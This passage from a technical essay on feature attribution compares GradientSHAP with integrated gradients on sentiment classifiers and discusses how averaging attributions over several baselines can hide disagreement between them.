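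Hentschel doesn't claim that the neutral reference suits every question. If the question is why a bank rejected an application, the natural baselines are accepted applications, much as Merrick and Taly argued. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the reference data for Shapley values.

*A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023) uses coalitions as baselines. Coalitions are groups of features that are present while the others are absent, and Shapley values come from comparing them. The method, called Shapley Integrated Gradients, selects a set of coalitions by proportional sampling. The paper reports tests on a simple grid world and on images.

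The baselines (2, 0) and (0, 3) have this form, since each keeps one token of the input (2, 3) and removes the other. The average of their attributions, (3, 3), is also the Shapley value when zero stands for absence, but using zero is still a choice. In a text, a coalition might keep "The film was" and drop "superb", which then needs a filler. If the filler is padding, the baselines differ in which words are missing but represent every missing word the same way, so a poor filler affects all of them.

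### The GradientSHAP results

Researchers have tested one sampling method on text, GradientSHAP. For each sample, Captum's version picks a random baseline from a user-supplied set and a random point on the path from that baseline to the input. It can also add noise to the input, but by default it adds none and draws five samples, so the default is the one-point estimate of expected gradients with k = 5.

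GradientSHAP generally scored below ordinary integrated gradients. The table gives average comprehensiveness over the nine combinations of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa with three sentiment datasets.

| Study and baseline token | GradientSHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Enguehard, mask | 0.231 | 0.386 |
| Enguehard, padding | 0.134 | 0.194 |
| Sanyal and Ren, padding | 0.181 | 0.198 |

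Enguehard's results may not show that averaging over baselines makes explanations of text worse, because GradientSHAP probably started from the same row of masks or padding as integrated gradients did. Enguehard doesn't report which baselines it drew from, but GradientSHAP's comprehensiveness was higher with the mask than with padding in all nine settings. If it had sampled training texts or random words, switching between the two tokens should have made almost no difference, as was the case for gradient times input.

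In that case there was nothing to average over, because with one baseline and no noise, GradientSHAP estimates the same integral as integrated gradients, using random points instead of evenly spaced ones. Five random points give a crude estimate. In the first example of integrated gradients, where f rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the path then stays flat, the correct attribution is 1. Five random points give 0.8 or 1.2 about 62% of the time, and 0 or 2 about 6% of the time. Enguehard mentions 50 steps for nearly all the methods but doesn't say whether GradientSHAP drew 50 samples.

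Sanyal and Ren's results are closer. GradientSHAP beat integrated gradients on all three scores for DistilBERT and BERT on IMDB, and for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes. For BERT on IMDB, comprehensiveness was 0.190 for GradientSHAP and 0.107 for integrated gradients. In that setting, with the same token, Enguehard got nearly the same result for integrated gradients but only 0.088 for GradientSHAP. So the settings of GradientSHAP, or its randomness, made a large difference. Sanyal and Ren's description of their experiments doesn't include those settings either.

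*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* ranked GradientSHAP and another fast method among the worst on all four of its datasets. It ran GradientSHAP in Captum, using what it calls the reference implementation. The paper doesn't state the number of samples or the baseline, which the study must have supplied because Captum has no default baseline for this method.

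The running times suggest that the comparison was uneven, with GradientSHAP computing far fewer gradients than integrated gradients. GradientSHAP took 0.047 seconds per text, and integrated gradients took 0.454 seconds with 300 steps, or about 0.0015 seconds per step. At that rate, GradientSHAP could have computed at most about 30 gradients. Fixed overheads would lower that number, which is consistent with the default of five samples. Captum's *algorithms comparison matrix* lists one forward and backward pass per sample for GradientSHAP, so 300 samples would have taken roughly as long as the 300 steps.

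Even a method called Gradient SHAP may use only one baseline. *Gradient Shap*, a manual page for Interpreto, a library that explains language models, describes random paths between the input and "a baseline (reference)". Captum accepts a single baseline, though its documentation recommends more than one. So none of the three studies shows how expected gradients would perform with a few hundred sampled texts as baselines.

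### Does the average hide disagreement?

In the two-token example, one baseline gives all the credit to the first token and the other gives all of it to the second. Their average, (3, 3), suggests that the tokens contributed equally. A baseline of (0, 0) also produces (3, 3), so a reader who sees only the attributions can't tell whether they came from that baseline or from averaging two that disagree.

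Merrick and Taly's loan model shows the same effect with real data. Averaging over all applicants hid the role of income, but comparing with accepted applicants revealed it.

A token's attributions can cancel out if they have opposite signs. If half the baselines give it 2 and half give it −2, the average is 0, the same as for a token that the model ignores. Taking the absolute value after averaging still gives 0, while taking it before averaging gives 2. Hentschel prefers averaging first when measuring importance across a dataset, but warns that small samples inflate the result. With five random baselines, this token's average can never be exactly 0, and its absolute value is 0.75 on average. In a ranking of words over thousands of texts, the token would then seem important only because of sampling noise.

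Reporting the spread alongside the average shows how much the baselines disagree. In the two-token example, each attribution has a standard deviation of 3, and each token ranks first for half the baselines. The standard error can't replace the standard deviation here, because it measures the precision of the average and falls to 0.3 with 100 baselines even though they disagree as much as before. For text, the share of baselines that rank the same word first is probably easier to read than a standard deviation. If the baselines fall into groups, such as positive and negative reviews, averaging each group separately can also show where the disagreement comes from.

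The spread also needs careful interpretation, because some of it is unrelated to the word itself. The additive model always treated "film" the same way, and the attribution varied only because different baselines had different words in its place. A large spread can therefore mean that the model uses a word differently in different comparisons, or just that the baselines vary. Drawing baselines that line up better with the input would reduce the spread that comes from the baselines.

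To report any of this, the user needs an accurate attribution for each baseline, which the one-point estimate doesn't provide. Twenty baselines with 50 steps each require 1,000 gradients per text. That is manageable for one text on a small classifier, but a dataset of 2,000 reviews would require two million.
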